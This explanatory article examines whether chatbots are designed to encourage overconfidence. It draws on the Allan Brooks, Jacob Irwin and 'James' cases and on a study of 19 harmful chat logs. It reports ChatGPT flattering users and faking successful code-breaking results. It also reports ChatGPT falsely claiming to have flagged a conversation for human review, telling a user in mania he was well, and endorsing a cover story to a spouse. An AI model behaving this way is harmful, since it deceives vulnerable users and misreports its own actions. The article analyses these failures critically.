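# Are AI chatbots designed to encourage overconfidence and claims of scientific breakthrough?

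## What does it mean to say that chatbots are designed to encourage overconfidence?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer typed messages in conversational language. Since 2025, some users with no scientific training have mistakenly come to believe, after long conversations with chatbots, that they had solved an open problem or founded a new branch of mathematics or physics. Critics say the companies designed their products to encourage such beliefs, and OpenAI has denied that it builds ChatGPT to hold people's attention. Much of the dispute is about the word "designed", which can mean at least three different things here.

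Senator Amy Klobuchar said at a US Senate hearing on 16 September 2025 that chatbots "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear", though the hearing was about harm to children and her concern at that moment was political polarization. Lima-Strong (2025) gives the whole exchange in *Transcript*. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the session, asked whether the companies were pursuing "a deliberate strategy" to "farm engagement", and added that "this isn't happening by accident". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, agreed with him. In written testimony on chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, Torney (2025) named some of the techniques, including constant validation of the user's emotions and follow-up questions that prolong the conversation.

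The strongest form of the charge involving a supposed discovery comes from a lawsuit. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had invented a new mathematics. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers allege that what happened to him was "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices". In Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*, an OpenAI spokesperson calls the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and says the company trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people toward real-world support. Similar claims have since appeared in other fields. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a suit over medication in which the plaintiff blames the chatbot's "repeated encouragement and constant praise".

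Before Brooks sued, OpenAI had answered the general accusation in a post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025). It wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also wrote that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. The two statements are compatible, but the denial is narrower than it looks because a return rate is itself an engagement metric, a measure of how much people use a product. A user who returns every night because ChatGPT praises his theory of everything counts the same as one who returns for help with spreadsheets.

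### How companies build a chatbot

Design can enter at several stages, and it looks different at each.

A developer starts by training a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text. Given the first page of a textbook, it writes more of the textbook, and given the first page of an amateur's proof that Einstein was mistaken, it may well write more of the proof, because its training documents include plenty of both.

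Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. Staff and contractors write example answers, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the network toward the kind of answer that people are predicted to prefer. The last step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A chatbot can learn to flatter without anyone at this stage writing an instruction to do so. Engineers choose which signals to reward, but the model's manner results from millions of small numerical adjustments, sometimes in directions that the engineers did not expect. This is the main reason "designed" is ambiguous for chatbots in a way that it isn't for, say, a slot machine.

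Intent is easier to identify in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. If a system prompt told the model to be encouraging about users' ideas, the company's staff wrote and approved that instruction.

The product built around the model includes rating buttons, suggested next questions, reminders to take a break and memory. Memory stores details from past conversations and feeds them into new ones, so a user's pet theory can carry over from one chat to the next. According to Brooks's lawyers, OpenAI turned memory on by default and, in April 2025, let ChatGPT draw on more of what it had recorded about a user. (Their complaint first defines memory incorrectly, as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, but later describes the feature correctly.) Such defaults are design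 in the everyday sense, because a product team chooses them and can quickly reverse them.

### Sycophancy and its neighbours

Sycophancy, in AI research, is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user beyond what the evidence supports. In a 2021 essay, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra sorted hypothetical future systems into Saints, Sycophants and Schemers. Sycophants did whatever appeared to satisfy the people overseeing them, whether or not it was what those people really wanted. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic led by Ethan Perez used the term for a behaviour they had measured in existing language models. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat back an answer that the user seemed to favour. The tendency was therefore documented some three years before the first widely reported cases of false discovery.

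The word "overconfidence" often covers three different effects. Suppose a user claims that his formula generates every prime number, and it doesn't. A chatbot can agree with the false claim, praise the user by telling him he has a rare mathematical instinct, or inflate the idea's importance by telling him the formula will upend modern cryptography. Each can easily occur without the others. A reply may correct the formula and still effusively praise the user's instinct. A reply may also describe a true and well-known identity as a historic breakthrough, in which case the mathematics contains no error but the user is badly misled about what he has.

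Grandiose framing means telling users that they or their ideas have exceptional, historic or world-changing importance. It deserves its own name because the usual tests for sycophancy can miss it. Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a model agrees with false statements, but they need someone who knows the field to judge whether an idea matters. A model could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. OpenAI's own tools apparently reflect this distinction. Brooks's lawyers describe OpenAI classifiers, programs that automatically label a chatbot's replies, which give separate scores for unwavering agreement, over-validation and affirming the user's uniqueness.

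A user is overconfident when they hold a belief with more certainty than the evidence warrants. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of a hundred claims should be right about roughly ninety of them. If only ten are true, that person was overconfident. An overconfident person can still be right by luck. A user can also receive a lot of flattery and believe none of it, so a count of flattering replies, which measures only what the chatbot produces, can't by itself establish that anyone's beliefs changed.

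A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. The term describes the conversation, not the user's medical condition. The more popular label, "AI psychosis", does seem to imply a medical condition, but it is not a recognised diagnosis. Clinical psychosis can include hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions, and several psychiatrists have objected that the press reports mostly describe delusions alone. Brooks's lawyers concede that the term is non-clinical and propose "AI-related delusional disorder", which isn't an established diagnosis either. Many people who believe they have made a discovery, including professionals, are simply mistaken.

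### Intended, accepted, incidental

An effect is *intended* if the company aimed to produce it, *accepted* if the company foresaw it and went ahead anyway, and *incidental* if it arose from optimising something else and the company did not foresee it. People who say that chatbots are "designed" to flatter often switch between these meanings without noticing. When the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced seven lawsuits against OpenAI, including Brooks's, it said that the company had released GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, "despite internal warnings" that it was dangerously sycophantic. This amounts to saying that OpenAI accepted the effect. The announcement also said that GPT-4o was "engineered to maximize engagement" through sycophantic responses, among other features, which amounts to saying that OpenAI intended it. At the Senate hearing, Torney similarly agreed with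 Hawley that the companies had a deliberate strategy, but when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the encouragement of self-harm happened on purpose, he called the tendency to agree with users "a fatal flaw", a term companies do not usually apply to features they want.

Internal goals, or targets that tied staff bonuses to hours of use, would help to prove that a company intended its chatbot to encourage overconfidence. The best evidence would be a record of an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product, showing that the more flattering version brought people back more often and that managers shipped it for that reason. An engagement target alone would not be enough. In Fortune (2025), Matthew Bergman, one of Brooks's lawyers, says that OpenAI, to increase "user engagement and market share", designed a tool that people could mistake for a companion. Even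 if he is right about the motive, that doesn't show that anyone chose praise as the means, or that anyone wanted users to believe false things. A speaker in Rev's *Chatbot Congressional Hearing* describes a looser connection, in which companies design chatbots to maximise engagement and the chatbots affirm "illogical beliefs" as a result.

The answer to "was it designed?" may therefore differ from one effect to the next, and a single yes or no would hide those differences. A company could intend a warm and complimentary tone, accept that some users will become overconfident, and never imagine that one of them would spend three weeks warning security agencies about his mathematics.

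Showing acceptance requires proof that the company knew of the problem and then decided to go ahead. Typical evidence would be a tester's warning that a manager overruled, or a bad test result that the company had before launch. The content of the warning matters as much as its existence. Brooks's lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week in spring 2024 to launch a day before a Google event, and that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this is damning evidence of haste. But the team whose time the lawyers say was cut evaluates catastrophic risks, so the cut is weak evidence that anyone had foreseen what ChatGPT would tell an amateur mathematician a year later. The lawyers also cite, as "OpenAI's own research", findings that people trust sycophantic models more and grow surer that they are in the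 right. Those findings appear to come from a study led by researchers at Stanford. If so, they show what outsiders had learned but don't establish what OpenAI knew.

Evidence that the effect is incidental would include surprise inside the company, a traceable cause in the training signal, and the same behaviour in models whose makers had no engagement to gain. On the last point, Anthropic found sycophancy in research models in 2022, before it had released a chatbot to the public, so the pursuit of daily users can't have been the cause there. OpenAI's account of its worst episode also suggests an incidental effect. The company says that an update in early 2025 made the model "too agreeable", and that it rolled the update back and changed how it uses feedback.

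The defence that an effect is incidental weakens once a developer knows about it, because each further month of shipping it looks more like acceptance. By 2025 no large AI company could plausibly claim not to know that models agree too much. It might still say that it had not expected a tendency to echo people's opinions to lead to weeks of praise for a nonexistent breakthrough. Whether that is believable depends on what its own testers and users had reported by then.

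### Blame and remedy

The three cases are very different by ordinary moral standards, and to some extent in law. The Brooks complaint sets out several legal theories with different requirements.

| Claim against OpenAI | What Brooks's lawyers say they must show | Sense of "designed" that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Incidental |
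| Failure to warn | Science at the time made the danger known or knowable | Incidental, if the company could have found out |
| Negligent design | The harm was reasonably foreseeable and OpenAI took too little care | Incidental, if a careful company would have foreseen it |
| Malice | OpenAI acted with conscious disregard for users' safety | Accepted |

None of these four requires proof that OpenAI wanted Brooks to believe in his mathematics. Blumenthal made the same point at the hearing with a comparison to cars: if the brakes are defective, the driver is not to blame for hitting the tree, and nobody needs to show that the manufacturer wanted a crash. Brooks could therefore win his case without settling the question of purpose, or lose it for an unrelated reason, such as failing to prove that ChatGPT caused his losses.

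The right remedy depends on why chatbots flatter users. If companies make them flatter on purpose because it is profitable, they won't use better training methods until that incentive changes. If companies knew about the flattery and released the chatbots anyway, the weak point is the release decision, and it would help to give testers or outside evaluators the power to stop a launch. If the flattery results from training on human approval, a ban on engagement targets could leave it almost unchanged, because chatbots would still learn it from the raters' preferences.

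State governments have so far responded in ways that cover both deliberate and accidental flattery. In December 2025 a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In the text on the Iowa Attorney General's website, they call sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", a term that implies intent because it normally refers to interfaces built to manipulate people. Yet the duties they invoke, as summarised by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), include warning users of risks and keeping defective products off the market, and a company can breach either by accident. Most of the remedies in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, also apply whether or not the flattery is intended. Another demand, highlighted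 in Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, does address motive. The attorneys general want companies to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about model safety, which would achieve a good deal if the flattery is a business choice but little if it is a side effect of training.

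## What happened to users who came to believe they had made a discovery?

The best-documented example of a false discovery claim, a user's sincere but mistaken belief that they have made a scientific or mathematical breakthrough, is that of Allan Brooks, the Ontario recruiter who is suing OpenAI. Brooks gave the New York Times an export of all his ChatGPT conversations. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed three weeks of them in an article whose full text is also online as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

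The transcript runs to more than 3,000 pages. Over more than 5,000 exchanges Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, so on average he typed fewer than 20 words and got about 200 back. Hill and Freedman read hundreds of pages themselves, used AI systems to search and summarise the logs, and checked their counts with code. ChatGPT's words and the counts therefore rest on the transcript, while Brooks's state of mind rests mostly on what he and his friends said afterwards. (The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, as the article disclosed.)

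### From pi to code-breaking

On 6 May 2025, Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. Its first answer, which his lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project quote, correctly described pi as the distance around a circle divided by the distance across it. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. When Brooks remarked that current methods of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

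Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher and former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, said the tone changed with that reply from "pretty straightforward and accurate" to flattering. Brooks had not yet proposed anything when the praise began. Physicists have worked in four dimensions for more than a century, and his remark contained no testable claim.

By midnight, eight hours after the first question, ChatGPT had described Brooks's vague idea about numbers and time as "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. In an interview with Michigan Public (2026), Brooks recalled that ChatGPT also said his lack of schooling was an advantage because it gave him a unique perspective,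 which is consistent with the list in the transcript.

ChatGPT named the framework "chronoarithmics". Its central proposal was that numbers are not static but can "emerge" over time. A mathematician couldn't work with this because it doesn't specify what emerges or by what rule. Some of ChatGPT's replies were more careful than they sounded. When Brooks asked whether the theory solved many mathematical mysteries, the reply was grandiose but contained hardly any false statements. ChatGPT wrote that if they were right "in even a partial sense", the theory "might" offer a new layer of mathematics.

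Five days in, Brooks began calling the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have once he was rich. During the first week he hit the limits of the free version and paid for a $20-a-month subscription. His lawyers quote a message in which ChatGPT recommended the upgrade so that the two could collaborate "almost like lab partners". ChatGPT praised Brooks and promoted a subscription in the same conversation, but the message doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI trained the model to combine the two.

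ChatGPT told Brooks that the framework had uses in logistics, astronomy, quantum physics and cryptography. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT at first wrote real programs to attack the encryption that protects payments and private messages. When the programs made little progress, it reported success. It also claimed that it could keep working while he slept, which it could not do. At 2:56 a.m. on 13 May, a week after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop. It replied that he had cracked 1024-bit keys and that his code would still work if he ran it outside the chat.

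Someone else can easily test such a claim by generating a key, keeping the secret part, and checking whether the program can recover it. Brooks didn't have the expertise to see that the results were fake, and he relied for expertise on the chatbot that was producing them. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who looked at the formulas and programs for the Times, was not persuaded by either. He said that the text mixed the precise technical meanings of words with their informal ones, and that language models asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat". A program can, for instance, print a success message without having done the work.

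Some of Brooks's overconfidence was a fairly sensible reaction to results that ChatGPT had invented. A user can discount praise as opinion, but a report that a test passed looks like evidence. An explanation of how chatbots learn to flatter would not explain the invented results.

### The warnings

The supposed success also made the theory seem urgent, because anyone able to break standard encryption could do enormous damage. ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn people, drafted the messages, and suggested that he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, among others. He also telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered write down his message. Hadas Gold of CNN, which also reviewed the chats, reports in *They thought they were making technological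 breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that ChatGPT found particular academics for him to approach and often gave him their contact details.

The only person who replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked for proof. ChatGPT interpreted the others' silence as a sign of how serious the findings were, and told Brooks that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable".

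Brooks's friends encouraged him as well. He texted a screenshot to his best friend, Louis, who replied that he might be onto something, and several friends were soon caught up in plans for companies and inventions. But on 19 May, Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was crazy and in some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that it did look wild from the outside, then told him, "This isn't delusion. This is discovery." It offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

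Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and Hill and Freedman found that ChatGPT reassured him every time. They put his total time at 300 hours over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. Reading probably took up only part of that, since an ordinary reader would get through a million words in about 70 hours. Brooks was also running code, writing to strangers and pricing laboratory equipment from links that ChatGPT had provided.

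The clinicians who spoke to the Times disagree about Brooks's condition. Based on hundreds of pages of the chat, Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought it significant that he was using cannabis throughout, but Brooks said he had smoked for decades without psychological trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July, after he had stopped believing in the discovery, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

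### How Brooks got out

By late May, the experts' silence had begun to bother Brooks more than it excited him. He asked ChatGPT whether the work might be a hallucination, and it answered that the work was sound. He then described what he and Lawrence had built, and what it could supposedly do, to Google's Gemini, which he used at his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the work, then conceded after a long exchange.

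Brooks says another chatbot, Gemini, broke his belief with its assessment, and both CNN and his lawyers give the same sequence. His lawyers add that he then consulted other AI products. But he was already looking for a qualified judge when he opened Gemini, after weeks in which nobody qualified would answer him. Nobody can know whether the same reply would have changed his mind in the first week, when ChatGPT was still producing new successes every day.

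Hill and Freedman also tested whether rival chatbots would have behaved better than ChatGPT. They gave excerpts of the conversation to two then-current models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, through the companies' developer interfaces. Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages and ended with one from Brooks, and the model was asked for the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

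The test was small, and Hill and Freedman do not give the number of trials. The excerpts also included ChatGPT's earlier flattery, so the models were continuing a spiral that another system had started and might never have started one themselves. Still, the test shows that Brooks's escape cannot be explained simply by Google having a sound product and OpenAI a faulty one. Hill and Freedman attribute the escape to the Gemini chat that helped Brooks receiving the whole fantastic scenario in a single opening message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece.

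### Steven Adler's analysis

After Brooks stopped believing in his discovery, he tried to report what had happened, and ChatGPT misled him again. Most of what is known about this comes from Steven Adler, who obtained the transcript and published an analysis of it on his Substack in October 2025. Adler had worked at OpenAI as a safety researcher for nearly four years before leaving in late 2024, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025).

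He ran part of the transcript through the classifiers that Brooks's lawyers cite, which OpenAI had developed in research with MIT earlier that year and then released publicly. They flagged 90.9 percent of ChatGPT's messages for affirming Brooks's uniqueness, 85.9 percent for unwavering agreement, 83.2 percent for over-validation and 81.8 percent for constant positivity.

These figures cover one conversation, titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", with somewhat more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, about 4 percent of those it sent Brooks in the three weeks. Adler notes on his chart that the rate varies by conversation, but Futurism reported the percentages as if they covered all of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. (Brooks's lawyers reproduce the chart correctly, but their footnote dates Adler's post to October 2024, seven months before the conversation.) The chart also gives no rates for an ordinary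 chat. A conversation about recipes might also have a high rate of constant positivity. Affirming the user's uniqueness, which had the highest rate of the four, is harder to dismiss as normal because ordinary help seldom calls for it.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI, it replied that it would escalate the conversation "internally right now". When he demanded proof, it told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. None of this had happened. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT Driving User Into Severe Mental Breakdown*, Wilkins quotes Adler, who calls this one of the most painful parts of the transcript to read and explains that ChatGPT can neither trigger a review nor see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation.

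Adler told Fortune that the messages were so insistent that he began to doubt his own knowledge of the system. He asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had acquired the ability since he left, and the company confirmed that it had not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Brooks, a recruiter, could hardly have been expected to know this when a former insider needed to check. Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support staff directly, and the early replies were largely generic, with advice about personalisation settings. A support agent eventually wrote that the case "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards".

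The false report matters because it came after the theory had collapsed. By then Brooks wanted to hear that the company would take his complaint seriously, rather than that he was a genius. ChatGPT assured him that it would, with the same kind of invented detail it had used for the code-breaking. Its apologies deserve similar caution. In a message of 24 May, ChatGPT listed the meals he had skipped and the agencies he had called, and his lawyers treat such lists as a sign that OpenAI was aware of his situation. The message shows that the model had access to these details, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had read them.

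Adler told Nolan that he didn't think delusions like these were "a glitch", because they are common enough and follow recognisable patterns. He attributed them to product design, the models' underlying tendencies, the ways some people use chatbots, and weak support from the companies. OpenAI replied that the interactions were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

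### Jacob Irwin's faster-than-light theory

Jacob Irwin began by asking for criticism. He was an IT worker in Wisconsin, aged 30 and on the autism spectrum, with no previous diagnosis of mental illness, and he had an amateur theory about travelling faster than light. He asked ChatGPT to find the flaws in it. The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) draws on interviews with Irwin and his mother and on a full review of his chats from 1 May. The discussions had started in March, so the earliest stage, including how ChatGPT first responded to the request for flaws, is less well documented than the rest. (The Journal's owner has a licensing partnership with OpenAI.)

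By May, ChatGPT had confirmed Irwin's theory. *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (Olson, 2025), which covers his later lawsuit, quotes it as ranking his system among the "most robust" ever proposed. When Irwin told ChatGPT that it sounded like a hype man, it answered that he "rewrote physics" and "built god-tier tech", and that this was history, not hype. It then teasingly offered to switch back to "RationalGPT" if he liked. The model could evidently produce text about a more sober manner, but it presented sobriety as a style Irwin might prefer and did not suggest that the physics called for it.

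Irwin planned to publish a white paper on an open-access research site on 24 May, his birthday. When he wrote that he hoped he wasn't crazy, ChatGPT replied that crazy people don't stop to ask. At a family dinner shortly before his birthday, his parents and sister questioned the thesis and asked how he had tested it. He said he had run everything by ChatGPT. When he told the chatbot that his mother was worried about his behaviour, it replied that she thought he was spiralling when he was actually "ascending". He was barely eating or sleeping by then, and when he asked whether he was unwell, it answered, "No. Not by any clinical standard."

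On 26 May his mother took him to an emergency room, where doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. He signed himself out of a psychiatric hospital after a day, soon returned and stayed 17 days, and had another manic episode in late June. Irwin says he would have gone to his mother for help if ChatGPT had confirmed his fears. The chats show that ChatGPT told him he was well during a psychiatric emergency, but they can't show how much of his illness it caused, because mania can itself produce grand ideas and sleepless typing.

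Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, reports the lawsuit's claims that Irwin spent 63 days in hospital between May and August and sent more than 1,400 messages in one 48-hour period, up from 10 to 15 a day. That would be about one message every two minutes without sleep, which is conceivable in severe mania, but the total may also include ChatGPT's replies. The lawsuit also quotes ChatGPT telling him that he was "the Timelord" and that his mother still looked at him as if he were twelve.

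His mother later asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong", and it wrote an account of its failures, including a failure to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode. The Journal called this an admission in its headline. But the chat log is much better evidence than this account, because the request presupposed that something had gone wrong, and a model that tends to agree with its user would write a confession even if it had no insight into its earlier replies.

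Andrea Vallone, a research lead on OpenAI's safety team, told the Journal that conversations like Irwin's are rare and therefore unfamiliar to the model. That would mean the effect was not designed, and it may well explain why ChatGPT failed to recognise mania, but it is less convincing as an explanation for ChatGPT's praise of his theory. Amateurs were sending physicists their theories about light and time long before chatbots existed, and chatbots are routinely asked to find flaws in arguments.

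### A home for a digital mind, and other cases

Besides Brooks, CNN's September 2025 report describes a man it calls James, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology. In May he began thought experiments with ChatGPT about the nature and future of AI. He was shocked when it recalled earlier chats without his pasting them in, because he didn't know that OpenAI had expanded its memory feature. He took the new ability as a sign of something more, and came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient and that he had to free it.

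Over nine weeks, James spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement, where he copied in commands that ChatGPT wrote for him. Chat logs he shared with Gold include ChatGPT's advice on hiding the project. He had told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, and ChatGPT approved of this cover story, calling it "disarming". James described the result as "very slightly cool". His belief was about a machine's mind, so it only loosely fits the definition of a false discovery claim. The engineering was real but limited, and he was mistaken about what he was building.

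James gave up his belief after reading the Times article about Brooks. He recognised his own situation about halfway through, and by the end he had decided to see a professional. He is now in regular contact with Brooks, who helps run a support group called the Human Line Project.

The BBC reported a partly similar case in 2026. A man it calls Taka was working on an app, and in chat logs the BBC saw, ChatGPT called him a "revolutionary thinker" and urged him to build it. According to the BBC's report, as republished by Hiru News, he later came to believe he could read minds, and says ChatGPT encouraged this too. An unsigned summary of the BBC's investigation by Audience Intelligence describes him as a Japanese neurologist who expected the app to change medicine and make him a millionaire. If that is right, professional training in a related field did not protect him.

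A milder example is *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*, an undated, anonymous and unverified post on OpenAI's user forum. The writer, who claims no technical knowledge, says that ChatGPT praised him for asking rare and unusual questions, which led him to ask stranger ones. It then told him that he had made a critical discovery about the system and should report it to OpenAI's headquarters, and he did. The post describes the same shift from praise to urgent outside contact as the Brooks transcript, but the writer apparently suffered nothing worse than embarrassment.

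All five of these people were using ChatGPT. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a short survey of reported cases that also covers conspiracies and supposed supernatural powers, also found that nearly all involved ChatGPT, and noted that it is the most widely used chatbot. In August 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, compared with tens of millions for its competitors, so it would account for most reports even if every chatbot were equally prone to the problem. The Times test is better evidence about other companies' models than the number of reported cases.

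### The cases compared

Brooks, Irwin and James left enough of a record to set side by side.

| | Brooks | Irwin | James |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting question | What is pi, in simple terms? | What are the flaws in my faster-than-light theory? | What is the nature and future of AI? |
| Requests for checking | More than 50 | Several, about the theory and his own health | None reported |
| Fabricated confirmation | Code-breaking and simulations that had not worked | Endorsement of the theory; no invented tests reported | Encouragement to treat the project as a "digital soul" |
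| Outside contact | Security agencies, academics, friends | Family, and a paper meant for a public site | None; he misled his wife |
| Exit | Gemini's assessment, after silence from experts | Hospital treatment, and hearing of similar cases | The Times article about Brooks |
| Main evidence | Full transcript, interviews, complaint | Chats from 1 May, interviews, complaint | His own account and the chat logs he shared |

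Brooks and Irwin both had doubts. They repeatedly asked whether they were wrong, and Irwin had opened by asking for flaws. But they were asking ChatGPT, which had endorsed their ideas all along, and they treated each reassurance as new evidence even though it came from the same source. When their families were sceptical, each man typed that scepticism into the chat and read ChatGPT's explanation of why his relatives couldn't see what he saw.

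The users who stopped believing did so because of something outside the conversation. This is unsurprising for Irwin, who needed medical treatment, but James was apparently persuaded by a newspaper article about a stranger with a different delusion. He learned from it that ChatGPT had written much the same things to someone else, which is hard to reconcile with being specially chosen, though the article didn't refute anything he believed about machine consciousness.

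OpenAI withdrew its notoriously flattering update in April 2025. Brooks asked about pi on 6 May, James's thought experiments began that month, and the replies the Journal reviewed in Irwin's log start on 1 May. So the withdrawn update can't be the whole explanation, and whatever produced these conversations was still present in the version that OpenAI had restored as more balanced.

These cases are also not independent. Brooks and Irwin are plaintiffs in the same group of seven lawsuits, and their lawyers call both men's experience "AI-related delusional disorder". James recognised his experience in an account of Brooks's, and the Times found Brooks through a comment he posted on Reddit. Reporters and lawyers hear from people who have realised they were wrong, or from their families. People who lost interest after a week, or who still believe their theories, have little reason to contact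 a reporter or lawyer.

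## How common is this, and what do the conversation logs show?

Nobody has measured how many chatbot users wrongly come to believe they have made a discovery. Researchers have closely studied a few conversations that went badly or searched large numbers of ordinary ones for warning signs. Journalists, support groups and companies have also published counts, but of other things.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the conversations themselves. It uses the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs are anonymous, but one participant believed they had discovered a new branch of mathematics and another a way to travel faster than light. Many of the 19 came from the support group that Allan Brooks helps run, and some had already appeared in widely read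 press stories, so adding them to the press cases could count some people twice.

### What the 19 logs contain

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, while the longest had 5,067. Three participants supplied 57 percent of the messages, and five supplied a single conversation each, presumably the one that had gone wrong. Of the chats labelled with a model, 81.0 percent were with GPT-4o and 11.8 percent with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. There is too little GPT-5 data to compare the two models, but Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusions in chats with both. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 such users, found the same kinds of behaviour in more recent chatbots.

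Nine of the 19 logs involved what Moore and colleagues call novel pseudoscientific theories. Some of these, such as a theory of telepathy between the user and a conscious chatbot, have little in common with Brooks's mathematics, but at least five resemble false discovery claims. One user came to believe, because of a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot proposed a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then helped to develop.

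All 19 participants also treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Based on the logs, Moore and colleagues think this belief often came first, and that some users then set out to make discoveries with a partner they believed was conscious. These were severe cases, and one participant died by suicide.

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each defining one behaviour by the user or the chatbot. They used a language model to score every message from 0 to 10 on how strongly it matched each definition, with earlier messages included for context. A score above a cutoff, usually 7 or 9, counted as a match.

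The code closest to grandiose framing covers claims that the user or their ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. It matched 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages. In one, a chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6 percent of messages, chatbots told users that other people admired them or would one day. Chatbots explained away contrary evidence in only 2.7 percent of messages, perhaps because users seldom brought any.

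These percentages are averages of the participants' individual rates, so the person with 121,415 messages counts as much as the person with 125. This keeps one prolific user from dominating the result, but gives a lot of weight to the five single conversations. The averaging method makes little difference to the figure for grand significance, which would be about 39 percent in the pooled logs if about half of all the messages came from chatbots.

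The most quoted result is that chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70 percent of their messages. The study defines sycophancy more broadly than usual, including restating what the user has just said, which any good listener does, and offering reassurance even without praise. The researchers' summary calls restating the most common sycophantic behaviour, at 36.3 percent, but their table lists positive affirmation at 65 percent. As with Adler's percentages for Brooks, the study gives no rate for ordinary conversations to compare the 70 percent figure with.

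### How far to trust the labels

The percentages depend on how the language model labelled each message, and Moore and colleagues checked its labels on 560 messages. For each code, they took ten messages the model had flagged and ten at random, and three people labelled each message. The people agreed with one another moderately well, with a kappa of 0.613, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model's agreement with the human majority was slightly lower, with a kappa of 0.566, and its labels matched the majority's 77.9 percent of the time.

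Most of the model's errors were false positives. In the randomly chosen half of the test, it flagged 49 messages as showing the target behaviour, while the human majority flagged 25. The model missed six of those 25 and flagged 30 others that the human majority did not.

Grand significance was one of the model's weaker codes. Of the 20 test messages for that code, the model flagged 13, and the human majority confirmed only four of those. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true figure would be about 12 percent instead of 37.5. Thirteen messages are too few for a precise correction, and they are compatible with anything from about 5 to 22 percent. The three people also disagreed with each other, and all three never agreed that a message was grand. For example, only one of them counted a reply telling a user that her painting expressed her "infinite potential" and "divine feminine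 soul".

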